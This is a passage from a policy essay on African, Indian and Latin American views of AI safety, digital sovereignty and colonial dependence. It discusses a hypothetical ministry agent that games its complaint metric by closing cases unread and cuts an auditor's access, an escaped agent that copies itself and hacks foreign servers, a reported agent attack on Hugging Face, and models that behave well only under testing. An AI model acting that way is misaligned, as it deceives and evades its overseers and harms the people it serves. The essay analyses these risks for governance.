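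Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan:

- policy that puts the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

Concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability was found in only 26.8 percent of the African countries measured, and no country had an office dedicated to AI safety. An institute could study loss of control if its staff chose to. Language tests could also help, for example by checking whether an AI agent that stops when told to in English also stops when told to in Hausa.

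Still, the plan mostly reflects the authors' fear that powerful states will concentrate on the technical side of safety and neglect social and economic harm. This is a mild version of the distraction argument, and it is more useful than the usual one because the authors propose an institution that could work on both.

Adams's centre, the Global Center on AI Governance, asks the technical question directly in a 2025 event announcement, *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The centre begins with the dispute over whether AI could ever override human control, quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the risk is somewhere between 1 and 99 percent, and then asks whether African institutions are prepared. Hinton's range is too wide to plan a budget around, but the centre plainly regards the question as one for Africa.

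Other African discussions of AI safety focus on dependence and jobs. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) draws on Segun's warning that automation could end technology outsourcing before African countries have benefited much from it. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, a summary of an expert round table, lists digital neocolonialism and data extraction among the outcomes Africa should avoid. The experts also recommended that countries using AI in critical infrastructure keep an alternative that doesn't rely on AI.

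This last proposal would help against both dangers. If a country keeps engineers who can run its grid by hand, the vendor can't charge whatever it likes, and officials can switch off a misbehaving agent without causing a blackout. It would be expensive, because the country would have to pay people to practise work the software normally does.

### Interviews in Lagos, Nairobi and South Africa

In *Could AI threaten humanity?*, an article for the Lagos-based technology publication TechCabal, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether they thought AI might one day endanger humanity, perhaps badly enough to kill everyone. TechCabal introduced the article with the worry that humans may lose full control of AI as it becomes more autonomous.

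A journalist picked the eight interviewees, so we can't infer from their answers what Africans in general think. The article is better evidence about editors, since at least one believed that African readers would spend 17 minutes on the subject.

Africanews' *South Africans voice growing concerns over AI's rapid rise* (2026) lists AI's ability to operate beyond human control among the public's worries, but the people it names spoke mainly about other things. Natheera Berdien, who trains call-centre staff, feared that AI would replace workers, though she also wondered how far the technology could go. Ben Kalambo, a model, worried about jobs and technology's growing influence over people's lives.

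*Kenyans weigh AI's promise and risks as technology transforms jobs* (Africanews, 2026) reports that in Nairobi, a computer science student was scared for his future career and a security expert warned about deepfake scams. Elisha Odira Abade, a professor at the University of Nairobi, agreed that AI could harm humanity "if not used responsibly". His concern fits misuse better than loss of control, since even a responsible user could lose control of a misaligned system.

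All three articles appeared in the second half of September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction from AI worldwide news. If the same journalists went back in a year, they might find people talking only about jobs.

### India and Latin America

In India, the philosopher Aakash Singh Rathore has written a book called *Will AI Murder Us All*. He told Hindustan Times in an interview that the danger is AI becoming "morally unintelligible", not evil. He fears it will pursue its goals by a logic that people can no longer understand or control.

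Rathore begins with safety researchers' orthogonality thesis, which he explains as the idea that intelligence and morality may be completely separate. He draws on Buddhist and Gandhian thought to argue that real moral growth comes from lived experience, vulnerability and a change of heart. This goes further than the thesis, which implies only that an intelligent machine needn't be good. If Rathore is right, a machine that has never been vulnerable may be unable to become good, even if it becomes more intelligent and its answers sound kind.

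He also rejects the idea that AI is inevitable. He compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Companies and governments keep going because they fear a rival will overtake them if they slow down for safety. The comparison explains the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic quite well, but most Southern countries have no role in it. Malawi, for example, has no frontier laboratory to slow down, so it can't help end the race by cooperating.

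*ഡിജിറ്റൽ ഫ്യൂഡലിസമോ?* ("Digital Feudalism?"), an article in Madhyamam, a Malayalam newspaper from Kerala, treats loss of control and economic dependence as parts of one story. It describes the warnings of human extinction and the attack by OpenAI's agents, then turns to the junior jobs in software, law and finance that have given many Indians a way into the middle class. Its claim that the agents hacked other servers without any human instruction is exaggerated, because OpenAI had told them to carry out attacks, though not that one.

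The article also explains a safety proposal in local terms. AI executives have suggested that independent monitors work inside their companies, and the newspaper compares these monitors to the observers India's central bank appoints to financial institutions. A reader in Kozhikode who has never heard of AI alignment can see from this what the monitors would be for.

Two of India's best-known novelists are more suspicious. The Indian Express' *The wealthy are planning for apocalypse* reports a lecture in New Delhi in which Amitav Ghosh listed runaway AI among the disasters that the very rich imagine and prepare to survive. Some of them, he said, regard the deaths of billions of people as "a comparatively trifling issue". Ghosh's point matters for lesser disasters, because people who expect to escape the consequences have less reason to be careful, though a bunker would be little use against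 a superintelligence trying to kill everyone.

Arundhati Roy goes further in *Apocalypse Now and Then* (2026), an essay that the magazine Equator published on 15 October. She argues that extinction warnings from Coxon and Hinton increase AI companies' power and will help them when they go public. She contrasts the attention that executives gave Coxon with their silence when Google dismissed Timnit Gebru. According to the copy on Savage Minds, she believes that companies that ask for regulation really want the government's permission to regulate themselves.

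Unlike many people who call the warnings a sales pitch, Roy accepts that the executives seem to believe them, and cites their bunkers as evidence. She also asks whether the arrival of AI is an ordinary moral panic or a "catastrophic rupture". The rupture she describes is mainly in language and trust, with people unable to rely on their own eyes and ears. This is closer to Couldry's fears about human judgement than to fears of a machine that nobody can stop.

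She comes closest to discussing loss of control when she writes about war. She argues that when AI systems help to choose targets, as in Gaza, nobody accepts guilt for the deaths. Yet commanders decided to use those systems and could have stopped using them. She objects that they deny a responsibility they still have, so she has not adopted the safety researchers' problem.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks"), a Spanish-speaking group, studies disasters that could threaten much of humanity, including those involving AI. It works on Spain as well as Latin America, so it isn't purely Latin American. The work of this group and a few Indian writers doesn't show how common the concern is in their regions. But India and Brazil nominated members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, so some of their experts have at least taken part in the discussion.

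### Is the agenda imported?

A critic of digital colonialism could reply that Abungu and his colleagues are spreading a foreign agenda, and that safety organisations in Cambridge and Oxford have recruited some Africans to repeat their arguments. Mollema has mocked fear of AI catastrophe as a preoccupation of white Northerners, and Gebru and Torres trace that fear to movements that wealthy people in the technology industry support.

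The scholars' affiliations lend the critic some support. When the CIGI paper came out, Abungu was affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and with the Institute for Law and AI. Iradukunda was a policy fellow with the Harvard AI Safety Student Team. Another author, Aquila Hassan, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, the American funder that AlgorithmWatch says makes superintelligence look too urgent. CIGI has received support from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, the businessman Jim Balsillie.

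The ideas came from the North too. In their passage on mass death, Abungu and colleagues take their explanation of how it could happen almost entirely from researchers in Europe and North America. *ai risk in africa*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise relies on Toby Ord, who works at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. This criticism applies less to Segun and colleagues, since only five of the 25 authors list an institution in Europe or Canada.

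But where an idea comes from doesn't settle who bears the risk. If an AI agent can escape from a test in California and attack a server in Nairobi, Kenyans are in danger whoever first described the problem. Similarly, rising seas threaten Tuvalu even though an American first measured the build-up of carbon dioxide, in Hawaii. Much of the early evidence for climate change came from scientists in rich countries, and in 1990 small island states formed an alliance that used it to demand that those countries cut their emissions. The comparison makes safety researchers' case look stronger than it is, though, because the island states had far better evidence than anyone has for loss of control.

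If a job at a Northern university makes an argument foreign to the Global South, most of the literature on digital colonialism is foreign too. Couldry and Mejias developed the theory of data colonialism while working in London and New York state, and Birhane wrote from Dublin about the colonisation of Africa.

Foreign money can still influence which questions people study. A law graduate in Nairobi may find a paid fellowship on AI catastrophe and nothing on land rights around data centres. If enough graduates face that choice, outsiders will come to mistake the donors' priorities for African opinion. Catastrophe would kill Africans too, so the risk matters to them, but that doesn't show that it matters most. So far there is little sign of donor influence in the writing itself. Abungu and colleagues, for example, devote most of their paper to poverty, war, dictatorship, manipulation and culture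 rather than extinction.

How scholars use an imported idea is more revealing. Rathore changes the orthogonality thesis by adding a Buddhist and Gandhian account of how anyone becomes good. Abungu and colleagues leave the theory of misalignment almost unchanged, and misalignment is the only risk they don't connect to conditions in the South. Segun and colleagues connect "loss of control" to the wars of the Sahel, but they turn it into a different danger, in which armed men control the machines.

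A more African account could start with a system that Africans already depend on, such as M-Pesa, Safaricom's payment service. A researcher would need to find out which AI agents could move money through it, whether Safaricom's staff could stop them without stopping everyone's payments, and how long Kenyans could manage on cash. These would be Kenyan questions even if the researcher had learned about misalignment from an Oxford philosopher's book.

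## Would the sovereignty these critics ask for give anyone control over an advanced AI system?

More sovereignty would help a government stop an AI agent that misbehaves inside one of its own ministries. It would do very little about an agent that escapes from a company abroad, because a country's rules on data, contracts and computers don't apply inside a laboratory in California.

Many people who want AI sovereignty in Africa don't mean self-sufficiency. According to iAfrica, Rachel Adams says sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". She asks instead for stronger control over sensitive data, better procurement rules, local infrastructure and skills, and clearer accountability for foreign suppliers. These demands are practical enough that we can ask what each would do if an AI system went wrong.

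### How dependent are African countries?

Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity. Per person, that is less than a twentieth of the capacity in the rest of the world. Africa's five largest markets together had less capacity than France in 2024.

Agwaibor (2026), in *Africa's AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem*, counts 223 data centres in Africa, 41 percent of them in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. He adds that foreign servers, mostly in Europe, handle an estimated 80 percent of the continent's internet traffic. The estimate covers all traffic, including film streaming as well as chatbot use, so it doesn't show how much of Africa's AI use depends on foreign servers.

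*Pushing Back from Big Tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026), a report for the news site Rest of World, found that Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa had each drafted an AI strategy in which they admitted relying too heavily on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta and treated this as a threat to security and sovereignty. Three of these countries are now past the draft stage. According to the OECD, Kenya and Nigeria adopted strategies in 2025, and Egypt updated its own that year. South Africa withdrew its draft in April 2026, after AI tools used to help write it had fabricated some of the citations.

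Governments that call a foreign supplier a threat usually fear that it will raise the price or cut off the service. Loss of control over AI is nearly the opposite problem, in which nobody can shut the system down.

### Kenya's stalled data centre

In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria in Kenya's Rift Valley, where underground steam drives power stations. They meant to open it by May 2026, but by August 2025 they hadn't broken ground.

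President William Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that he said the project needed a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and that Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to turn it on. He had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was using the example to promote a $38 billion plan for energy and other infrastructure.

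The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which follows a Bloomberg report, gives a different explanation: Microsoft wanted a guarantee that Kenyan public bodies would buy a set amount of computing every year, and the government wouldn't promise enough. Both accounts could be true, but the second fits better with what Semafor's sources said, which is that the National Treasury never approved the funding. A treasury is more likely to object to a purchase guarantee than to a shortage of steam. PC Gamer reports that a senior Kenyan official told an interviewer the plans were "not failed or withdrawn", so the companies may still build something smaller.

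Ruto's figure shows how much more power advanced AI needs than ordinary computing. A third of 3,000 megawatts is 1,000 megawatts. An industry association that Agwaibor cites estimates that all of Africa needs at least 1,000 megawatts of new data-centre capacity, spread over 700 facilities. If Ruto is right, this one site would have used about as much power as all 700. A country that can afford a data centre to store its tax records may still be very far from running the most capable AI systems on its own soil.

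If the companies had built the centre anyway, it would have stood on land that belongs to KenGen, Kenya's state-controlled electricity producer. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) describes G42 as leading on infrastructure and Microsoft as supplying the software and the cloud platform. According to Khusoko, an East African business site, G42's ties to China delayed the security clearances for advanced chips, so American officials had a say as well.

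If an AI agent on those machines had begun to misbehave, the Kenyan government could have cut the electricity, stopping the agent and everything else that ministries and businesses were running in the building. Officials would have had to ask Microsoft to do anything more precise. The purchase guarantee would also have made it expensive to leave, since Kenya would have kept paying for computing it no longer wanted. It might still have been able to run a different company's model on the same machines.

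Agwaibor writes that the country which hosts the computers "shapes the inference", the process by which a trained model produces its answers. The plans for Olkaria suggest otherwise, since Kenya would have contributed the land and the steam. His claim that whoever owns the servers sets the terms is more convincing. Jani (2026), who also draws on research in Kenya, argues in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that pursuing digital sovereignty can sometimes make a country more dependent. A foreign-run data centre that a government presents as a national achievement could easily have that effect.

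### An agent in the ministry and an agent on the loose

Suppose Zambia's welfare ministry uses an AI agent to handle complaints about missing cash payments. The agent's developers trained it to keep the number of open complaints low. It starts closing complaints without reading them, and when an auditor reopens some, it removes her access to the system.

Suppose that a company in California is testing a much stronger agent. The agent copies itself to rented servers in several countries, then breaks into other computers to get more processing power, including one that belongs to Zambia's electricity company. Nobody has reported an AI system doing all of this, but parts of it have happened in the break-in at Hugging Face and in laboratory studies where models copied themselves.

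The table shows what five common instruments of sovereignty would do in each case, assuming that the ministry's agent, unlike the Californian one, can't copy itself elsewhere.

| Instrument | Agent misbehaving in the ministry | Agent escaping from a company abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data localisation | Keeps records within reach, and lets officials cut off an agent that runs abroad | Almost nothing |
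| Procurement terms | Limit what the agent may do, and secure its logs and a right to stop it | At best, an early warning from the supplier |
| Local computing | Lets officials shut down the machines, if their own staff run them | Lets officials remove copies from those machines only |
| Home-built or open-weight model | Lets officials change or stop it without a vendor, but leaves them to make it safe | No control, though local services can carry on if foreign ones fail |
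| Powers to audit and withdraw | Find the fault and end the use, if there are skilled staff and a substitute | Ban the product at home, but can't inspect the laboratory without permission |

### Data and contracts

Whitehead (2026) observes in *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa* that African debates about digital sovereignty have often centred on where data sits, how it crosses borders and who has authority over it. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia recently rejected agreements linked to the United States that would have moved their citizens' health data abroad. Keeping the data at home is a sensible way to protect patients, but it does little to affect how an AI agent behaves. A human or AI hacker can reach a server in Lusaka over the internet as easily as one in Dublin, and perhaps more easily if the Dublin server has better security staff.

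In the ministry, data localisation helps almost by accident. Adeola Bojuwoye, who works on Nigeria for the non-profit Digital Impact Alliance, says governments are leaning towards "segmented" arrangements, in which the data stays in the country but foreign computers process it. This protects privacy only weakly, because the records still reach the foreign computers. But the agent then depends on a connection to the complaints that a technician in Lusaka can cut, which would stop it from closing any more of them. If the law also requires the agent's logs to stay in Zambia, the auditor can find out which complaints it has already closed.

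Procurement terms can do this more deliberately. Zawya's opinion piece *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI?* defines sovereignty as "agency under constraint", which in practice means control over who selects a government's AI systems, who can inspect and modify them, and who can switch providers. It objects that governments are buying systems they can't audit and may never be able to leave.

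Zambia's contract could allow the agent to close complaints but never to change anyone's access, and could give the ministry's staff the right to stop it without calling the supplier. These terms bind only the supplier, so somebody also has to build the limits into the software and check that they work. The right to stop the agent is of little use unless the staff can still handle complaints themselves.

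The Zawya piece says that sovereignty "rarely disappears in a single moment". Governments lose it gradually, as contracts tie them to one vendor and outsourcing erodes their own skills. A passive loss of human control over AI is similarly gradual.

Some arrangements hardly look like purchases. Ayantola Alayange, a researcher at Adams's centre, says that in Anthropic's partnership with Rwanda, someone else absorbs the company's cost of getting people to adopt its product. He says the partnership looks like a good deal because Rwandans get training and the government can improve its services. Officials who are already used to a tool when they negotiate over price and permissions will find it harder to walk away.

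A contract could at best require an early warning about the agent from California. The company could give that warning only if it knew what had happened, and OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Zambia might also have no contract with the company whose agent escaped.

### Machines and models

African companies are beginning to build computing infrastructure for AI, mostly with foreign technology. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, opened what it calls an AI factory in South Africa with Nvidia in March 2026. One aim of a $60 billion African fund, announced in Kigali in 2025, is to supply 12,000 Nvidia processors to centres in five countries.

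Owning a data centre doesn't by itself give a country control over the systems running in it. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that some North African countries had built data centres, put their data in them and then hired outside companies to manage them. She concluded that a country needs "meaningful control". If an outside company holds the passwords, Zambia could own all the machines in a data centre and its technicians could still have no way to stop one program without unplugging every machine.

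Hilda Barasa, also of the Tony Blair Institute, argues that no single African country has enough work for a data centre, so a region should build one together. Sharing would probably save money, but the governments would have to agree beforehand on who could shut the centre down. Malawi might not want to lose access to its hospital records for a day so that a complaints agent in Lusaka could be stopped. Barasa herself says that coordination is expensive and that governments are always tempted to negotiate alone.

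Local computing gives a country a small amount of control over the escaped agent. The agent needs machines to run on, and Zambia could find and delete any copies on its own machines. But Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's computing capacity, so nearly all the copies could be elsewhere.

Building a model at home removes the vendor. TechCabal Insights' *Africa's AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem* describes Nigeria's N-ATLAS project as concentrating on carefully chosen data and on models for fields such as farming, health and law, rather than trying to match the largest systems, which cost billions. This may be an advantage for the complaints desk, because a small model that can only sort messages by topic is much less likely to evade an auditor's checks than one that can plan ahead and write its own software.

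An open-weight model from abroad is cheaper and more capable. Once the ministry has downloaded it, no company can alter it, raise the price or take it away. But the ministry has to do the safety work itself. If the model learns to hide complaints, there is no supplier to repair it. A fault in Zambian software is also no easier to notice than one in American software. A free model doesn't necessarily bring independence either, since several open-source African projects receive grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud.

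Neither kind of model restrains the agent from California, but both would let the ministry keep working if it had to disconnect from foreign services during an attack. That is well worth having, though it protects Zambians from only some of the consequences.

### Audits, and the power to withdraw

An auditor with legal powers and technical skills is the best protection in the ministry. She can ask why the number of complaints fell so quickly, check the agent's records against a sample of claimants, and order the ministry to stop using the agent. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) proposes public registers of the AI systems that governments use, which would also list incidents and explain how to complain. A claimant in Kitwe who had heard nothing for months could use such a register to check whether an AI system had read her letter.

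South Africa's withdrawn policy is a small example of both parts of this power. The mistake was hard to notice because invented citations look like real ones, but once people noticed it, the document was easy to withdraw. With an AI agent that pays pensions or runs a power grid, it is hard both to notice a mistake and to withdraw the system.

Even with sovereignty, an audit can fail because an AI system might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Researchers in rich countries with full access to a model haven't solved this problem, so an African regulator with the same access couldn't be expected to solve it either. Access would still let her check the company's claims instead of having to trust them.

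All five instruments weaken as the agent becomes more capable. If the complaints agent could copy itself to a server in another country, cutting the connection in Lusaka or closing the data centre would no longer stop it. The ministry's problem would then become the second one. Limits on access matter most before this happens, since an agent with no permission to send files abroad has fewer ways to copy itself there.

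Withdrawal is even less effective against a system Zambia never adopted. A government can ban a foreign product, although Abungu and colleagues doubt that people would stop using it. But a ban wouldn't keep out an AI agent that breaks into the country's computer systems.

### "Where control should reside"

An October 2026 article in Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, connects autonomous AI agents with sovereignty more directly than most writing on either subject. Its two writers, who work at the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa at Stellenbosch University, begin with the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI agents can get around technical controls. They say that people need to monitor AI systems more closely as the systems become more autonomous.

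They then argue that foreign companies develop most of the AI systems that Africans use, often under foreign law, so African governments have little control over how those systems are "developed, updated, audited, deployed and, where necessary, withdrawn". They conclude that South Africa should decide which AI systems it needs, how to govern them and "where control should reside". They also want African countries to pool their resources and negotiate together.

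They are suspicious of the companies too. They report that 1,386 AI workers signed a statement in July calling for international cooperation on ways to slow AI development if necessary. But they add that leaders of the same companies had supported President Trump when he revoked his predecessor's order on AI. Cynics, they say, attribute the change to fear of China. The writers still treat the Hugging Face attack as a real warning, unlike critics who use this kind of argument to dismiss the danger.

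The argument is weak where it moves from the attack to the question of where control should reside. OpenAI was in charge of those agents in July and still failed to keep them within bounds. If the South African government had owned the same agents, its officials would have had the same trouble, probably with fewer experts to help them. Before a government asks where control of the most advanced agents should reside, it has to ask whether anyone can control them.

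The article comes closer to this when it tells companies that import AI models to ask whether the models are "governable or beyond their control". A bank in Johannesburg could ask that about any model, South African or foreign. The powers on the writers' list are also largely those the welfare ministry would need. The article is one of the few in this literature to extend the language of sovereignty to the behaviour of AI systems, though it treats the two kinds of control as one.

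### What the official texts say

The African Union's strategy is mostly about development, but it also mentions human control. It cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on member states to "maintain human control over AI" and wanted this written into human rights law. That was a year before ChatGPT, so the idea was present in Africa before the recent warnings from American companies. But the strategy mentions the resolution in a survey of earlier efforts and doesn't make it a recommended action.

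The strategy's chapters on risk, governance, safety and international cooperation never use the phrase "loss of control". They define a safe and secure system as one that "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access", and in which data breaches don't occur or are quickly found and fixed. The complaints agent did something its owners didn't want, but it would still meet this definition because no intruder got in and no data leaked.

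A passage on war comes closer, warning that AI systems could wrongly predict a conflict and that each side might then respond to the other's preparations until the prediction came true. Nobody in this scenario misuses the system. The strategy also asks the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It doesn't explain what those risks are, but it doesn't dismiss them as a distraction.

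The strategy is more definite about sovereignty. It warns that the influence of AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, and says African governments and companies should provide most of the investment. It also proposes a regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to build new, large-scale AI systems with a significant effect on African societies. Read literally, this proposal covers OpenAI's next model, which seems to be more than was intended. OpenAI has no obvious reason to apply, and the strategy gives the board no way to make it apply.

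The leaders of the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, published a joint statement on governing AI in July 2025. ITWeb Africa reports that they wanted a global framework that respects sovereignty, development and ethical responsibility, and limited their guidelines to non-military uses. The guidelines therefore exclude armed drones, which are among the systems people would most urgently need to be able to call back.

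By September 2026 some Southern governments were speaking about control in the safety researchers' sense. In *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, Molobela (2026) reports how South Africa's ambassador to the United Nations, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, explained why his country would raise AI at the General Assembly. Nkosi said that technology companies themselves had called for slower development because of "uncontrolled models and some rogue behaviour by AI systems". He took the companies' warnings as a reason for governments to act, whereas Seymour and Roy treat them as a sales pitch.

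That week a group of countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. *22 shtete kërkojnë që inteligjenca artificiale të mbetet "nën kontrollin e njeriut"*, an Albanian news report, counts 22 countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, while Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) counts 20 and the European Union. The declaration refers to the Hugging Face attack, as the Greek news site Enikos reports, and calls for compulsory tests before companies release their models, with enough access for independent evaluators, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

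### Inspecting someone else's laboratory

None of the five instruments provides a check on the Californian agent before it escapes, but the declaration asks for one. It suggests that UN members consider an international body that could set standards, verify that companies meet them and call governments together when AI models pass certain levels of capability. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like the body to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

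The United States and China didn't sign. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His refusal is itself a claim to AI sovereignty. If Zambia may decide such things for itself, the United States may also decide to keep foreign inspectors out of San Francisco.

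Critics of digital colonialism can reply that sovereignty has never included a right to endanger other countries. A country can object when another country upstream poisons a river they share, and an escaped AI agent would cross borders faster than a river does. This is a good reply, but it relies on a limit to sovereignty, because protecting Zambia from the Californian agent requires someone who can overrule a US decision about companies on US soil.

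Some versions of the demand for sovereignty could make loss of control more likely. President Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models and be able to audit the systems it uses. He also said that France would take part in the race to build frontier models. Better auditing would help everyone, but more frontier laboratories would mean more places from which an AI agent could escape, and more governments with a leading domestic company to protect from inspectors. African countries are unlikely to add to these risks soon, since projects like N-ATLAS don't aim to build frontier models.

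President Lula of Brazil complained in the same debate that a handful of technology companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the United Nations. He could support the same inspectors as Stubb, Lula because the companies are not accountable to anyone in Brazil, and Stubb because their AI agents may not be under anyone's control. Neither president can send the inspectors in without American or Chinese consent.

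## Does opposing colonial dependence give a reason to demand human control of AI?

Opposing colonial dependence gives a reason to demand human control of AI only when combined with a belief about how dangerous AI is or how much human work it will replace. Someone who objects to foreign rule but is sure that AI will never be more than a tool can ignore loss of control without contradicting themselves. There are three arguments for connecting the two concerns, based on consent, dependence and conquest.

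### Consent

1. Foreigners wrong a people when they make decisions that could gravely harm it and give it no say.
2. Companies in a few countries are building AI systems that people may lose control of, which could gravely harm people everywhere.
3. Most of the world's peoples have no say in whether or how the companies build these systems.
4. The companies therefore wrong those peoples, and anyone who opposes colonial rule because it denied people a say should oppose this too.

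The claim that most peoples have no say is easy to support. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, makes this claim about everyone outside the two leading countries. Abungu and colleagues come close to the whole argument when they call it unjust for people in the Global South to die from Northern technology, but they put more stress on who benefits than on who decides. The full argument, as presented here, is a reconstruction.

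The argument has a good precedent in the history of nuclear weapons. In February 1960 France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara. Kwame Nkrumah, who had led Ghana to independence three years earlier, froze French assets in protest. Ghana had been a British colony, but the wind could carry fallout there from the French test, and Nkrumah treated the test as a colonial act.

The weakest premise is that foreigners wrong a people whenever they endanger it without giving it a say. Indian coal plants add to flooding in Bangladesh, and Bangladeshis have no say in whether they are built. If all such decisions needed foreign consent, no country could build very much. A defender could limit the premise to risks that are grave, avoidable and taken mainly for someone else's benefit. The French bomb fits that description, but people disagree about whether AI does.

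Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the Global South may benefit most from AI. *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that at the summit in India he wondered whether the country's economy could grow by 20 or 25 percent a year, and admitted that this sounds absurd. At 25 percent, the economy would double in just over three years. Amodei sells AI, so we should discount his forecast heavily. But if he is even partly right, a slowdown agreed in Washington would also impose a loss on Indians who had no say in it.

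The need for consent is therefore a reason to give people a say over AI. It is a reason for human control only if they would use their say to demand it, and some might instead vote to risk losing control.

### Dependence

The second argument comes mostly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which says that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels.

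1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will do so much of the work that governments and companies no longer need most people.
3. People whom an institution no longer needs lose influence over it, even if they can still vote.
4. Critics of digital colonialism object when people depend on institutions they can't influence, so they should object to this too.

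Kulveit and colleagues argue for the first three premises. The fourth, which brings in colonialism, is a reconstruction.

A café serves coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI did the work, workers would lose their wages, and companies would gradually stop making things for people who couldn't pay. Any company that kept its human staff out of kindness would lose business to rivals that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government, where AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and in culture, where AI systems could make, choose and pass on most of what people read and watch.

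Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with a "rentier state", one that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Suppose a government raises $8 billion of its $10 billion budget by taxing its people's work. A long general strike would ruin it, so it has to listen to them. If the $8 billion comes from oil, it can pay the army and a few powerful families and ignore almost everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. A dictator with oil still needs human soldiers, who may refuse to shoot, but AI could replace them too.

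The comparison with oil states is, if anything, too optimistic about poor countries, because an oil state gets the oil money. If software from California replaced clerks in Malawi, the profits would go to California, and the Malawian government would lose the clerks' taxes without getting any of that money. Malawians can't vote in California, and their government might end up depending on grants from a foreign government or company that needed nothing from them.

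Kwet worries that people depend too much on the firms, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will have too little need for people. The two concerns fit together because people who depend on an institution that doesn't depend on them have nothing to bargain with.

Being needed by colonizers didn't always protect colonized people, but it sometimes gave them bargaining power. King Leopold's agents in the Congo needed Africans to collect rubber, and forced them to do so by taking hostages and killing people who refused. But in October 1947, African railway workers in French West Africa began a strike that lasted more than five months. They won much of what they wanted because the trains couldn't run without them. If AI had run the trains, the French could have held out indefinitely.

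The weakest premise is the forecast that institutions will stop needing most people. The Philippine outsourcing industry was still adding workers in 2024. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one and Kasirzadeh's, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if the forecast is right, people might keep their influence longer than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. But Norway still needs teachers and soldiers, so it only partly tests whether people keep their influence when institutions stop needing them.

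This argument calls for a different kind of control from the other two. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system might obey its owner, so an off switch on each one wouldn't help. People would have to keep enough of the work, money and public offices to be able to refuse. Giving everyone a share of AI profits through the state would be risky, because the state could threaten to stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

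### Conquest

Writers on superintelligence sometimes compare it to the arrival of a stronger coloniser. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, develops the comparison at length, using conquerors whose small forces defeated much larger societies. These writers make the comparison, but the argument that follows is a reconstruction based on it.

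1. Conquest was wrong because a stronger power seized other peoples' land and lives for its own purposes.
2. An AI system could become much stronger than any human society.
3. It might have purposes that conflict with people's own.
4. Anyone who condemns conquest therefore has a reason to stop companies from building such a system until people can control it.

The comparison shows that large numbers don't keep a society safe. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He had help from many thousands of Tlaxcalans, who saw a chance to defeat their Aztec enemies. Similarly, a company or government might give an AI system more and more power in order to beat a rival.

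The weakest premise is that the AI system might have hostile purposes. The Spaniards wanted gold and converts before they landed, but Seymour would deny that a language model wants anything. The history of Mexico can't settle whether an AI system would have its own aims, because it shows only what a stronger party with such aims may do.

The decolonial critics Mitchell and Chaudhury argue that writers on extinction care mainly about the future of white people, and Mollema mocks white Northerners who fear losing their dominance. On this view, a comparison with conquest uses real victims to illustrate what might happen to people in the North. It can also suggest that the Spaniards won because they were more intelligent, which is roughly what colonisers used to claim. Smallpox and the Spaniards' Tlaxcalan allies explain the victory much better.

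Writers can avoid the second mistake by discussing power rather than intelligence. The first objection is partly about manners, but it is fair. Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of how a culture can flourish artistically yet have little influence, and suggest that human culture as a whole may end up in the same position. The passage describes the marginalisation without mentioning the conquest that caused it. A reader from one of those peoples might wonder why this outcome became alarming only when it threatened everyone else.

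### Would a slowdown freeze the hierarchy?

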